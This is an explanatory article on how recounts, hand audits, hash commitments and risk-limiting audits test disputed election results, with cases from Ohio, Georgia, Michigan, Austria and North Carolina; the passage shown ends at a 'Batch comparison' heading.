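# Rerunning a process to settle disputes over automated systems: recounts, audits, reproducible computation and AI

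## What does it mean to rerun a process, and what can a rerun show?

Rerunning a process means carrying out all or part of it again to check its result. Election officials do this when they recount ballots, programmers when they rebuild a program from its source code, and AI researchers when they put a model through the same test twice. People who suspect that an automated system made a mistake, or that somebody tampered with it, often ask for a rerun because it lets them compare two results without having to understand how the system works. How much the comparison can show depends on what changed between the runs and what stayed the same.

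In a November 2026 race for a seat in Ohio's legislature, the first certified results gave the Republican, Ed Schimmel, a lead of 40 votes over the Democrat, David Fournier. A margin (the gap between the reported result and the nearest different outcome) that small triggers an automatic recount in Ohio. While preparing for it, election workers in Lucas County found that their tally left out 2,567 ballots from the first two days of early voting. Staff had rebuilt the election database to fix a fault in the ballot layout, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results*. They saved the early results on external storage devices but never imported them back. The paper ballots had stayed in secure storage, and officials noticed the error because they had thousands more physical ballots than counted votes, according to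 Knutson (2026) in *Ohio county explains how 2,500 uncounted ballots flipped closely watched state House race*. With the missing ballots included, Fournier led by 312. The county recounted the race on 3 December and certified the new result the next day.

### Four remedies that go by the same name

Someone who doubts a result and says "run it again" could be asking for any of four things.

| Remedy | What stays fixed | What changes | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
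|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Inputs and procedure | Only the occasion | Random error; tampering that touched only the first run | Bugs; tampering that is still in place; bad inputs |
| Recount by another method | Inputs | The way of counting | Random error; bugs; tampering with the counting process | Missing or altered inputs |
| Independent reproduction | The question | People and tools, sometimes the data | Random error; bugs; tampering with the process; with new data, bad inputs too | Mistakes that both parties share |
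| Holding the event again | The rules | The inputs and everything that follows from them | Very little about the first result | Whether the first result was right |

Lucas County could have responded to doubts about the 40-vote lead with a re-execution, by having its computer add up the election database again. A different total would have pointed to a random error, such as a failed file transfer, or to someone having altered the first total. The two totals would have matched, however, because both would have come from a database that lacked the 2,567 results.

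A recount can use a different method to count the same ballots. In Georgia, the tabulators read a QR code on each printed ballot, while the election workers who audit the ballots by hand read the printed words, according to News From The States. A bug in the software that reads the codes doesn't affect a person reading the words, so comparing the two counts can expose it. But people miscount, so the two counts can differ even when the software works. When Georgia's counties counted 328 batches of ballots by hand in November 2022, 279 matched the machine totals exactly, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2022 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Results* (2022). All but one of the others differed by no more than the office expected from hand counting. Anyone who changes the method should therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match,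 before seeing the results.

Independent reproduction goes further, because another party tries to reach the result with its own tools and sometimes its own data. Lucas County had a small, informal version of this. By her account in Mock (2026), *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat*, Fournier's wife, Sarah, compared the state's early-voting data with the county's certified results, found a mismatch and reported it to the election board. She counted no ballots, but the state's data helped her because it did not come from the county's rebuilt database. Disagreements are harder to interpret in a reproduction, because when the people, the tools and the data all differ, any of them might be the cause.

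Unlike a recount, a repeat election replaces the first result without checking it, and so does training an AI model again from the beginning. Voters may have changed their minds or stayed at home, so whoever wins the second time, the result doesn't prove whether officials counted correctly the first time. Sometimes a repeat is the only option, because nobody can recount votes that left no record. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, mention a voting system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and the authorities had to hold part of the election again.

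### Prover, verifier and chain of custody

The party that claims a result is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. In Lucas County the election board was the prover. The verifiers were observers sent by the state's chief election official, the political parties and the two campaigns, as ABC News reported in *Recount begins in Ohio county* (2026). The ballots and the paperwork belonged to the board. The records usually belong to the prover, and this is a weakness. A prover who can alter them between the first run and the second can make almost any rerun confirm the claimed result.

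The standard way to show that nobody altered a record is chain of custody, a documented history of who held it. In Michigan, each precinct's pollbook lists the serial numbers of its voting machines and the number on each machine's locking seal, and poll workers compare these with the machines on election morning (Votebeat, 2026). After voting ends, officials seal the ballots in containers and write down the seal numbers. The election-audit guidelines in *Best Practices* make chain of custody and strict accounting for every sheet of paper preconditions of a good audit, and they call for this protection to last until every audit and recount is over.

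A small lapse in custody can make a recount differ from the original count. In one Georgia batch from November 2022, the hand count found 11 more votes for each of the two leading candidates than the machine count had, and 4 more for the third. The county's election superintendent concluded that test ballots had probably been mixed in with the real ones, without the watermark or other mark that should have set them apart. If so, the counts disagreed because they had different inputs, and an auditor could not have learned that from the numbers alone. In a more contested case, the FBI in 2026 seized Fulton County's ballots and other records from the 2020 election, as PBS News (2026) reported in *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records seized*. Anyone who counts those ballots now has to rely on the county's records up to the seizure and on the FBI's records after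 it.

### When two runs agree and are both wrong

Suppose that 1,000 people vote, 520 for Adams and 480 for Baker, but the scanner's settings file swaps the two names. The scanner reports 520 votes for Baker. Officials feed the ballots through again and get the same figures, so the two runs match but both give the wrong winner. A second scanner from the same manufacturer, loaded with the same file, would repeat the error, whereas a person reading the ballots would find 520 votes for Adams.

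This is a common-mode failure, an error that affects the original and the rerun alike. The less independent two runs are, the less their agreement shows. Suppose each run has a 1 per cent chance of naming the wrong winner. If the causes of error are independent, both runs will be wrong once in 10,000 times. If half of that 1 per cent comes from a cause that the runs share, both will be wrong at least once in 200 times, or at least fifty times as often. Repeating the run on the same scanner does not reduce the risk from the shared cause.

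Rivest and Wack proposed a design principle for voting systems to address this problem. They call a system software-independent if a bug or alteration that nobody has noticed in its programs can never produce a wrong result that nobody could discover. The software may still fail, but any failure that changes the winner must leave evidence outside the software.

A touch-screen voting machine that keeps no paper record does not meet this condition. Its software wrote the only record of the votes, so a "recount" uses the same software to read the same memory. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) proposes a thought experiment to distinguish software-dependent systems from software-independent ones. It supposes that an adversary can secretly replace any of the software. If the adversary can then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is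 software-dependent. An ordinary bug missed in testing can do the same damage as an adversary. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system", and he does not accept code inspection as a solution because he considers it effectively impossible to find every error in a complex program.

Adding a second computer does not necessarily help. A draft US standard would have let voting machines qualify by keeping two electronic records on systems from different vendors. Rivest and Wack recommended dropping that option because both checks would still depend on software, and they doubted that a rule requiring separate vendors would work in practice. They also distinguished strong software independence, which lets officials correct a wrong outcome from the surviving records without holding the election again, from the weak form, which only lets them discover that something is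 wrong. Lucas County had the strong form because its 2,567 ballots were in storage.

Many Georgia voters, however, make their choices on a screen, and a ballot-marking device prints the ballot. If the device printed the wrong name, the scanner and the hand counters would both count the wrong name. *When Audits are a Distraction* (2024), a critical paper on Georgia's 2020 audit, quotes the state's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, as saying that the full hand count proved "no votes were flipped". A hand count can support that claim about the scanners, but not about the step from screen to paper, where only voters who read their printouts could notice an error. Rivest argues that such devices still count as software-independent because enough voters will notice a pattern of wrong names. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, and that voters may need more education if it turns out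 to be false. The Carter Center, a nonprofit that sends observers to elections, says studies show that voters often do not check their printouts. The hand count is therefore weak evidence against misprinted ballots, though none of this is evidence that any device in Georgia misprinted one.

### Fixing the record before the check begins

A hash function can protect digital records with less work than custody logs require for physical objects. It turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Georgia uses, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 string.

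These properties allow a prover to make a commitment. The prover computes the hash *H(x)* of a record *x* and publishes only the hash. The verifiers then do their work without having seen *x*. Afterwards the prover releases *x*, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the prover did not change the record in between. The hash also keeps the record secret until its release, provided that the contents are hard to guess. Anyone could discover a single vote total between 0 and 5,000 by hashing all 5,001 possibilities, so cryptographers usually add a long random string to a short record before hashing it.

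Georgia used a commitment for its audit of the US Senate runoff in December 2022, when 138 counties counted a random sample of ballots by hand. The state wanted the public to be able to compare the hand counts with the machine counts. But the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* explains that publishing the machine totals in advance might have led people to ask whether the auditors had a "number to hit". So before the counting started, the office published one SHA-256 hash covering the machine totals for every batch and the ballot manifests, which list the containers, the batches in each, and the number of ballots in each batch. It released the files later. The state could not adjust its totals to fit the hand counts, and the counters had no published batch totals to aim for. The office's *Post-Election Audit of Senate Runoff Confirms System Accuracy* (2022) reports that 386 of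 the 409 batches in the sample showed no change in any candidate's total.

A commitment's effectiveness depends on the order of events, because a hash protects only against changes made after it is published. For the general-election audit a month earlier, a state official posted the hash on Twitter at 9:53 on the morning of 17 November, the same morning counties began to count. That sequence was looser than the one in December.

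A commitment also doesn't show whether a record is true, since a file of wrong totals can be hashed like any other. The Carter Center, which had 40 observers at the November audit, found that counties built their ballot manifests from files exported from the tabulation system, and recommended making the manifests independently of that data. Lucas County's error shows why. If officials there had drawn up a manifest from a database that lacked 2,567 ballots, the manifest would have lacked them too. An audit that sampled from that manifest could never have picked one of the missing ballots, and the manifest's hash would still have matched. To find the missing ballots, somebody had to count the paper in the storeroom or check a separate record of how many people had voted.

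The recount gave a well-supported answer to who had received more votes in the 44th District, but the argument continued. Schimmel's campaign requested records "to try to get to the bottom of what actually happened", though he said it was too early to commit to legal action. Frank LaRose, the Republican secretary of state who ordered the recount to go ahead, said that the county board had lost the public's trust through sloppy work and would have to rebuild it. A rerun can show that a result is correct, as far as its inputs and method allow, but people may still not believe it.

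## What have recounts and repeat elections found?

A recount rarely changes the winner. *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025* (Otis and Williams, 2026) covers 7,437 statewide general elections in the United States. Officials completed a full recount in 37 of them, and three of those recounts put a different candidate ahead. Otis and Williams work for FairVote, a group that campaigns for changes to US voting rules. Their analysis leaves out district contests such as the one in Lucas County.

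### How a full recount runs

A close result triggers an automatic recount in 26 states and Washington, D.C., according to *How Do Election Recounts Work* (Greene, 2026). In 41 states and D.C., someone can request one. The limits vary. Georgia lets a losing candidate request a recount when the margin is within 0.5 per cent. Ohio's automatic threshold is also half a percentage point. Fournier's corrected lead in Lucas County exceeded that, but LaRose ordered the recount anyway.

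County officials usually do the counting. In North Carolina, for example, a candidate in a close race requests a recount after the counties have finished checking their totals, and the county boards then recount in public and at their own expense (North Carolina State Board of Elections, *The Recount Process in North Carolina Explained*, 2026). In a machine recount, workers feed the paper through scanners again. In a hand count, small teams read every ballot. The Carter Center (2021) observed that Georgia's 2020 hand count used two-person boards, with separate panels to rule on doubtful ballots.

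Those rulings matter because some voters tick the oval, circle it or mark the paper beside it instead of filling it in, and somebody has to decide what they meant. In Georgia, county officials and members of both parties look at the ballot together, according to *The whole story on the 23 Hand Marked Paper Ballots*, a post on the Georgia political blog Peach Pundit. Two groups can disagree about the same mark. On one ballot from June 2026, a voter had made a dark mark just outside the oval. The original count recorded no vote, but reviewers who saw the ballot later thought the voter's choice was clear.

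A scanner that misses a mark once will often miss it again, so a rescan and a hand count can produce different results. North Carolina used both on a 2024 race for its Supreme Court. Carolina Journal's *Final machine recount shows Riggs, Griffin both losing 110 votes* reported that scanners recounted 5.5 million ballots and left Allison Riggs 734 votes ahead of Jefferson Griffin, with each candidate losing 110. Officials then counted a sample from all 100 counties by hand. Riggs gained 70 votes and Griffin gained 56 because people could read votes that the machines could not, according to WFAE's *NC won't order full hand recount of ballots in NC Supreme Court* (2024). Griffin needed to gain on Riggs in the sample to get a full hand recount, but he fell 14 votes further behind, so the state board refused to order one.

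The same pattern appears across the country. In about two-thirds of the statewide recounts up to 2023, both sides' totals rose, according to FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*. Winners gained 0.08 percentage points on average and runners-up 0.07, so most of the newly found votes cancelled out. These are the three races in which they did not:

| Race | Lead in the first count | Lead after the recount | Shift |
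|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | Rossi (Republican), 261 | Gregoire (Democrat), 129 | 390 |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | Brock (Republican), 137 | Salmon (Democrat), 102 | 239 |
| Minnesota US senator, 2008 | Coleman (Republican), 215 | Franken (Democrat), 225 | 440 |

All three reversals came from hand counts. In Washington, an earlier machine recount had left Rossi 42 votes ahead. Most of the change in Vermont came from places where officials had written down the wrong totals on election night. In Minnesota, the two campaigns spent months disputing unclear marks on ballots.

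The average recount moved the margin by 536 votes, or 0.03 per cent. The 34 recounts that upheld the result had a median starting margin of 0.18 per cent, six times the average shift. Otis and Williams therefore recommend automatic recounts for margins below 0.1 per cent and no recounts on request for margins above 1 per cent. FairVote argues that hopeless recounts are expensive and can feed unfounded doubt. One candidate in Colorado paid $256,000 for a recount of a race she had lost by 14 points, and gained 13 votes.

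But an average from ordinary elections is a poor guide to an election in which something large went wrong. A swapped settings file can move any number of votes, and the missing results in Lucas County moved the margin in one legislative district by 352 votes. A strict limit on recounts is safe only if some other check would catch such an error. Otis and Williams accept this and want states to pair the limit with audits that expand when discrepancies turn up.

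### Georgia counts one race three times

Joe Biden's 2020 win over Donald Trump in Georgia is probably the most thoroughly recounted result in recent US history. Counties counted about 5 million votes by scanner, then by hand, then by scanner again.

| Count | Biden's lead in Georgia | Votes for president in Fulton County |
|---|---|---|
| First count, by scanner | 12,780, later corrected to 12,670 | 524,659 |
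| Audit, by hand | 12,284 | 525,293 |
| Recount, by scanner | 11,779 | 523,779 |

Georgia law required an audit of one contest, and Raffensperger chose the presidential race. The margin was so small that his office decided to count every ballot instead of a sample. The count took the counties six days, according to WABE's *AP Declares Biden Winner In Georgia After Audit Confirms Results*.

The hand count exposed mistakes in four counties (Scanlan, 2020, *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia*). Three had each failed to upload a memory card, and the card with the most votes, from Fayette County, held 2,755. The fourth, Floyd County, had never scanned one batch of ballots. Gabriel Sterling, who managed the state's voting system, thought Floyd's error was more dangerous because no routine check would have caught it. He said the other three counties would have found their cards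 if they had compared their records properly.

In Georgia's audit, the total number of votes in the hand count differed from the machine count by about 0.1 per cent. VotingWorks (2020), which helped to run the audit, puts the normal difference at 1 to 1.5 per cent. The counties did very well by that measure, but a normal difference of that size also means that a hand count is too rough to establish an exact margin. VotingWorks claimed only that the audit confirmed the winner.

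Trump then requested the third count. Biden's lead fell by 891 from the certified figure, and Fulton County more than accounts for the drop. Biden lost 932 votes there between the two machine counts and Trump gained seven, according to Swann's *Fact-checking misleading claims of 2020 election fraud in Fulton County, Georgia* (2024). Sterling called the discrepancy "a little worrisome" but noted that it was too small to change the outcome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After third count, Georgia again certifies Biden’s election win* (2020).

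State investigators later found 3,075 duplicate ballot images from Fulton's recount but could not tell whether the county had also counted those votes twice. A spokesman for Raffensperger argued that it had not, because 3,000 extra votes would have raised the total, which instead fell by 880. That argument is not conclusive, since leaving out other ballots could have offset any double counting. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution confirmed from the images that double counting in the first count had given Biden 31 extra votes. The State Election Board reprimanded the county in 2024 and ordered it to accept an independent monitor.

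Biden led by more than 11,000 votes both when people read the paper ballots and when scanners read the codes, and the documented errors that favoured him are far smaller than that. Critics argue that three counts with known errors cannot confirm one another. This is a good reason not to treat the margin of 11,779 as exact, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Biden won.

The examination continues. In July 2026 the FBI had 260 analysts checking records from Fulton's election, according to Groves's *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia’s 2020 election* (2026). In November a judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board a digital copy of the records the FBI had seized. A judge stopped the handover a day later, according to Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026).

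### Outsiders find 197 missing ballots in Humboldt County

In November 2008, Humboldt County in northern California let volunteers make their own count of its ballots. After officials had finished with the ballots, the volunteers ran them through an ordinary office scanner. One volunteer, Mitch Trachtenberg, had written a free program called Ballot Browser to count the votes in the scanned images.

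The volunteers found 197 more ballots than the certified result included. The cause was a bug in GEMS, the Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold) program that the county used to add up its votes. When an operator deleted a later batch of ballots, GEMS could also delete the first batch without warning. California's secretary of state investigated and withdrew approval of that version of GEMS.

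As in Lucas County, adding up the database again would not have found the missing ballots. The volunteers found them because they used the same paper ballots as the official count but nothing else from it. They needed the county's permission to handle the ballots, which most election offices don't give.

### Michigan stops a recount

After Trump won the 2016 presidential election, Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate, asked for recounts in three states that he had narrowly carried. A group of computer scientists and lawyers had called for recounts because they worried that hackers might have tampered with the voting machines. One of the group's leaders, J. Alex Halderman, nevertheless thought it more likely that the polls had been wrong. In Michigan, where Trump led by 10,704 votes, Stein also pointed to 87,810 ballots on which the machines had found no vote for president. A hand count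 could have shown how many of those voters had left the question blank.

Stein filed for a recount in Michigan on 30 November and paid a fee of $973,250. Michigan's policy was to count every ballot by hand, and it had to finish by 13 December for Congress to treat its result as settled. The Trump campaign argued that the state could not finish in time, and the state's election board split 2–2 along party lines. Counting went ahead for three days before the courts ended it. A state appeals court had ruled that Stein was not an "aggrieved" candidate, because she had finished fourth and no recount could have made her the winner.

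Such a rule is defensible, since state officials thought the recount might cost taxpayers up to $4 million. But it leaves the decision to the candidates who might win, and the runner-up, Hillary Clinton, had not asked for a recount. The machines' readings of those 87,810 ballots therefore went largely unchecked.

Wisconsin finished its recount, and Trump's lead grew by 131 votes. Each county could choose its own method, and a judge declined to order a statewide hand count. Where a county only rescanned its ballots, a close match with the first count was weak evidence against the hacking the recount was meant to investigate.

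### Auditing pictures of ballots

In 2020, Georgia took six days to count a single race by hand. The state now also checks results using images of each ballot saved by its scanners. A company called Enhanced Voting analyses the images with its own software, which reads the printed words rather than the QR code on ballots from ballot-marking devices and looks for filled ovals on hand-marked ones. The software then compares each reading with the scanner's electronic record of the same ballot, and people review whatever it can't read.

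For the May 2026 primary, the company checked 2,081,900 ballots and all 1,785 contests before the state certified the results. The company's own *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026) reported 159 discrepancies and no wrong winners. In 74 cases, people or machines had interpreted a voter's mark differently. Another 69 arose because counties had exported the images and the vote records at different times, so the software compared one ballot's image with another ballot's record. The company separately listed a further 102 ballots that were too hard to read.

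The other 16 discrepancies were machine errors, 12 of them in Candler County. Officials there had disqualified a candidate and apparently removed his name from a scanner's settings but not from those of a device that printed ballots. Because the QR code stores a voter's choices by position, the scanner misread the positions after his name. A "Yes" on a local sales tax became a "No". A rescan would have repeated the error, but the audit caught it because it used the printed words, which were correct.

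Raffensperger said that the audit proved the count accurate "beyond a shadow of a doubt". His office also used it to argue for ballot-marking devices. *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) noted that 143 of the 159 discrepancies were on the 43,833 hand-marked ballots, and projected almost 17,000 discrepancies if 5 million people marked their ballots by hand. After a runoff in June, the office made a stronger claim in a press release titled *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026).

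Peach Pundit objected that the company's own report did not support that headline. Seven of June's 23 discrepancies came from a printing problem and one from a mistimed export. The May projection has the same flaw. Excluding the 69 export mismatches, which changed no vote totals, cuts it by about half, to about 8,400. The comparison is also uneven because auditors can see what the voter did on a hand-marked ballot but only what the device did on a printed one.

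A more basic objection is that the images come from the equipment under suspicion. A scanner with malicious software could record a false vote and save a false picture to match. Matt Bernhard, who co-wrote the report, had shown with colleagues in 2019 that software can alter ballot images automatically. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes counties supply genuine data, and that the voting system cannot prove this by signing its images cryptographically. They consider checks of the paper ballots essential and recommend doing them as well as image audits. An image audit can cover every contest and catch errors in settings or records, while a hand count of even a sample of the paper tests whether the scanners recorded votes correctly.

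### What no recount can repair

Every kind of recount depends on the ballots being complete and genuine. In 2016 Michigan let the original figures stand, without a recount, in any precinct where the number of ballots did not match the number of voters in the pollbook and officials could not explain the difference. The rule kept suspect ballots out of the recount, but it also left the least reliable counts unchecked. A pollbook can show how many ballots are missing, but not which candidates they were for.

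A recount also cannot remove fraudulent ballots once they are mixed with valid ones. After Georgia's hand count in 2020, Jenna Ellis, the Trump campaign's legal adviser, said that it had "simply recounted all of the illegal ballots" and demanded that the state match signatures again. She was right that a recount doesn't test who cast the ballots, but that is not evidence that any were illegal. Matching signatures could not have corrected the count either, because voters sign the envelope, not the ballot, and officials separate the two to keep the vote secret. Checking the envelopes can still show whether fraud took place. State investigators examined about 15,000 of them in Cobb County that December and found no fraudulent ballots.

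When a ballot-marking device prints the wrong choice, only the voter can catch it. Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how often voters do in a mock election where the devices changed one choice on every printout. Without prompting, fewer than 7 per cent of participants told a poll worker that something was wrong. Reminders and written lists of choices to compare against the printout helped considerably. Even if enough voters complain to reveal a pattern, officials can only stop using the device. They can't work out what earlier voters had chosen, so if the race is close enough they may have to hold it again.

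### When the authorities order a new vote

In July 2016, Austria's Constitutional Court ordered a repeat of that May's presidential runoff, in which Alexander Van der Bellen had beaten Norbert Hofer by 30,863 votes. Hofer's party had challenged the result, and the court found that officials in 14 districts had opened or handled postal votes too early or without the required witnesses. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with a vote. Under the court's standard, it was enough that the violations could have influenced the outcome, and they affected 77,926 votes, more than twice the margin. A recount would not have helped, because it could not show what had happened to the ballots while no authorised person was watching.

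In North Carolina, the state election board rather than a court decided whether to repeat the November 2018 election in the 9th Congressional District. Mark Harris, a Republican, had led Dan McCready, a Democrat, by 905 votes. The board heard evidence that an operative for Harris's campaign had paid people to collect absentee ballots, which is illegal there, and that some of those people had filled in votes. State law allows a new election when irregularities taint the whole result and cast doubt on its fairness, even if nobody can show that they changed the winner. Harris denied knowing about the scheme, but in February 2019 he called for a new election himself, and the board voted unanimously to hold one.

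Austria voted again in December 2016, after faulty glue on the postal envelopes caused a further delay. The candidates were the same, and Van der Bellen won by about 348,000 votes, but the electorate had changed. Turnout was higher, and some voters had turned 16 and joined the rolls. North Carolina's new election differed even more from the original. Harris did not run, and another Republican, Dan Bishop, beat McCready by about 3,800 votes in September 2019. Roughly 190,000 people voted, compared with 283,000 the first time.

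## How does a risk-limiting audit check a result from a sample?

In a risk-limiting audit, people read a random sample of the paper ballots and keep enlarging it until it gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the sample never provides that evidence, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. The audit is therefore a spot-check (rerunning randomly chosen parts of a process instead of all of it) that can become a full recount. When the margin is wide, a few hundred ballots can be enough to check a race in which millions of people voted.

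Before 2006, American audits generally compared hand and machine counts for a fixed percentage of votes or precincts, according to the course notes *Auditing Elections*. Checking a fixed percentage means checking more votes than necessary in a landslide and too few in a close race. Researchers then asked how many ballots auditors would have to read to be likely to find at least one error. That was a poor question, because anyone who checks enough hand-marked ballots will find one that a machine misread. An audit needs to establish whether the errors are large enough to have changed the winner.

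### What a 5 per cent risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit fails to correct a reported outcome that is wrong. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, devised these audits, and the definition in Stark (2022) adds that the correction must come before the outcome becomes final. Writing α for the risk limit:

P(no full hand count, given that a full hand count would show a different winner) ≤ α

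"Wrong" refers only to the winner. The totals can be slightly off in every precinct without making the outcome wrong in this sense.

A 5 per cent risk limit means that if a result is wrong, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the audit. People often misread this as a 5 per cent chance that a result which has passed the audit is wrong. Calculating that chance also requires knowing how common wrong results were before the audit.

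Suppose 100,000 contests go through such audits and 100 of them have the wrong winner. On average, at most 5 of the 100 go uncorrected, while the 99,900 correct results all stand, so at most about 1 in 20,000 of the unchanged results is wrong. Now suppose the audit and its risk limit are the same, but somebody has rigged 90,000 of the contests. Up to 4,500 false results survive alongside 10,000 correct ones, so as many as 31 per cent of the unchanged results are wrong.

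### From the storeroom to the stopping rule

The audit relies on the paper ballots, so officials should first check that none are missing or added. *Auditing Elections* calls this a compliance audit. Officials confirm that the number of ballots they sent to a polling place equals the number that came back voted, spoiled or unused. They check that the voted ballots don't outnumber the signatures in the pollbook, and they compare each seal with a photograph from the day they applied it. If the ballots fail these checks, the audit may confirm the wrong winner even if every ballot is read correctly.

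Next, officials draw up the ballot manifest, a list of the ballot containers and how many ballots each one holds. They must do this without data from the voting system, according to *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods*, a guide by Verified Voting, a nonprofit that promotes verifiable elections. In a comparison audit, they also commit to the machine's results before anyone knows which ballots the audit will check.

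Officials then use a public dice roll to select the ballots. In Georgia in May 2026, twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die to make a 20-digit number called the seed, as Homan (2026) reported in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*. A published algorithm turns the seed into a long list of numbers that nobody could have predicted. Anyone who runs the algorithm on the same seed gets the same list, so observers can check that officials pulled the right ballots. Nobody should know the seed in advance, because an insider who did could limit any falsification to records the audit would skip. With twenty people sharing the rolls, no single person can choose the seed.

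Each number on the list corresponds to a ballot in the manifest. If box A holds 400 ballots and box B holds 250, number 517 is the 117th ballot in box B. Workers fetch that ballot and read it by eye. In a ballot-polling audit, they record only what the paper shows. In a comparison audit, they compare their reading with the machine's record of that ballot or of its whole batch.

After each draw, or each round of draws, officials use a stopping rule to determine whether the evidence is strong enough to end the audit. If it isn't, workers draw more ballots. Officials can also stop sampling at any point and count every ballot by hand, which doesn't increase the risk. They can overturn a result only after a full hand count.

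### Ballot polling: testing the result against a tie

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) provides the simplest and most widely tried stopping rule. In a two-candidate race where the reported winner has a share *s* of the votes, the auditors keep a running ratio that starts at 1 and shows how much better the reported result explains the sampled ballots than a tie would.

If the report is right, a randomly drawn ballot is for the winner with probability *s*. In a tie, the probability would be 1/2. A ballot for the winner therefore multiplies the ratio by *s* ÷ 1/2, or 2*s*. By the same reasoning, a ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − *s*). After *n* ballots, *k* of them for the winner, the auditors can stop if

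(2*s*)^*k* × (2(1 − *s*))^(*n* − *k*) ≥ 1/α

With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the ratio has to reach 20. If the reported result is 56 to 44, a margin of 12 points, each ballot for the winner multiplies the ratio by 1.12 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.88. If the sample splits exactly 56 to 44, the ratio is about 2.1 after 100 ballots, 4.2 after 200, 8.7 after 300 and 17.9 after 400. It passes 20 soon after.

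The threshold is 20 because the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the reported winner at every draw. If the race was a tie, she is as likely to multiply her money by 1.12 as by 0.88. These average to 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, since otherwise she would come out ahead on average. This result, known as Ville's inequality (1939), holds however often the gambler looks at her money, so auditors may check the ratio after every ballot. An ordinary significance test would lose its guarantee if they repeated it that way.

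A tie is the hardest wrong outcome to distinguish from a narrow win, so it sets the limit. Other wrong outcomes are less likely to pass the audit. In the earlier example of a scanner with two names swapped, Adams won by 520 votes to 480 but the scanner reported the reverse. A ballot-polling audit would bet on Baker, multiplying the ratio by 1.04 for each Baker ballot and by 0.96 for each Adams ballot. Because most of the ballots are for Adams, the ratio tends to shrink, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most about 1 in 8,000.

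The average sample size follows from the logarithm of the ratio, which grows with each ballot by an average of

*s* ln(2*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln(2(1 − *s*))

when the reported shares are correct. For a 12-point margin this is 0.0072. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, and dividing 3.0 by 0.0072 gives about 415 ballots. Since the last ballot usually carries the ratio a little past 20, the average comes to about 420. With a 1-point margin the growth is only 0.00005 a ballot, and the average is about 60,000. For small margins *m*, the sample size is close to 6/*m*², so halving the margin quadruples the work. The number of voters doesn't enter into the formula. A town and a state with the same margin need the same sample, provided the town has enough ballots to make sampling worthwhile.

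These are averages, and an unlucky draw can take much longer. Officials also fetch ballots in rounds, which can waste some of the evidence. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a 75 per cent share for the winner, a 10 per cent risk limit and rounds of 20 ballots. The ratio passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but has fallen back below it by the 40th, so auditors who check only at the end of each round must continue to the 80th. The paper's alternative rule, ATHENA, takes round size into account. For the state margins in the 2016 presidential election, it needed about half as many ballots as BRAVO for a 90 per cent chance of finishing in one round.

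### Ballot comparison: looking for the errors

Ballot polling uses the sample to estimate who won, so it has to account for chance variation in which ballots are drawn. A ballot-level comparison audit instead looks for the machine's mistakes. It needs a cast vote record for each ballot, which shows how the machine read it. The auditors first add up all these records to check that they produce the reported result. Then they draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

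Suppose a million people voted and the machine reports 560,000 votes to 440,000. For the loser to have actually won or tied, errors must account for the whole lead of 120,000. A misread ballot can add at most two votes to the lead, which happens when the machine records a vote for the winner and the paper shows one for the loser. In that case, at least 60,000 ballots, or 6 per cent, must have been misread. If the auditors draw 52 ballots at random, the chance of missing every misread one is at most 0.94 to the power of 52, or about 4 per cent.

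An error that changes the outcome must be at least as large as the margin, so a modest random sample is likely to reveal it. Whoever caused the error may have chosen which precincts, machines and ballots it affected, but that doesn't help them avoid detection if the sample is drawn at random afterward. The audit can easily miss smaller errors and doesn't guarantee finding them.

The formula that auditors use leaves some room for mistakes. Another set of course notes, *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, works it out in full. The notes use the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead divided by all the ballots in the audit, including those with no vote in the race. If a sample of *n* ballots contains no errors, the auditors can stop when

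(1 − *m*/2γ)^*n* ≤ α

Here γ is a safety factor slightly above 1. If γ were exactly 1, a single two-vote error would force a full hand count, even if a worker had merely pulled the wrong ballot from the box. With γ at 1.04 and a 5 per cent risk limit, the sample size is roughly 6.2/*m*, or about 52 ballots for a 12-point margin and 620 for a 1-point margin.

Auditors have to check more ballots when they find errors that made the lead look too big. In the 12-point race, an error that overstated the lead by one vote, such as a vote for the loser that the machine recorded as blank, adds about 11 ballots to the sample. A two-vote error adds about 55, which roughly doubles the sample. Errors in the other direction reduce the sample, though by less.

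The method also requires workers to match each sheet of paper to its record, which older polling-place scanners generally don't allow. Outsiders who want to check the arithmetic need the machine's records as well as the paper. Ballot polling avoids both problems, and observers can follow it by looking at the ballots, but it can't identify which ballots the machine misread.

### Batch comparison

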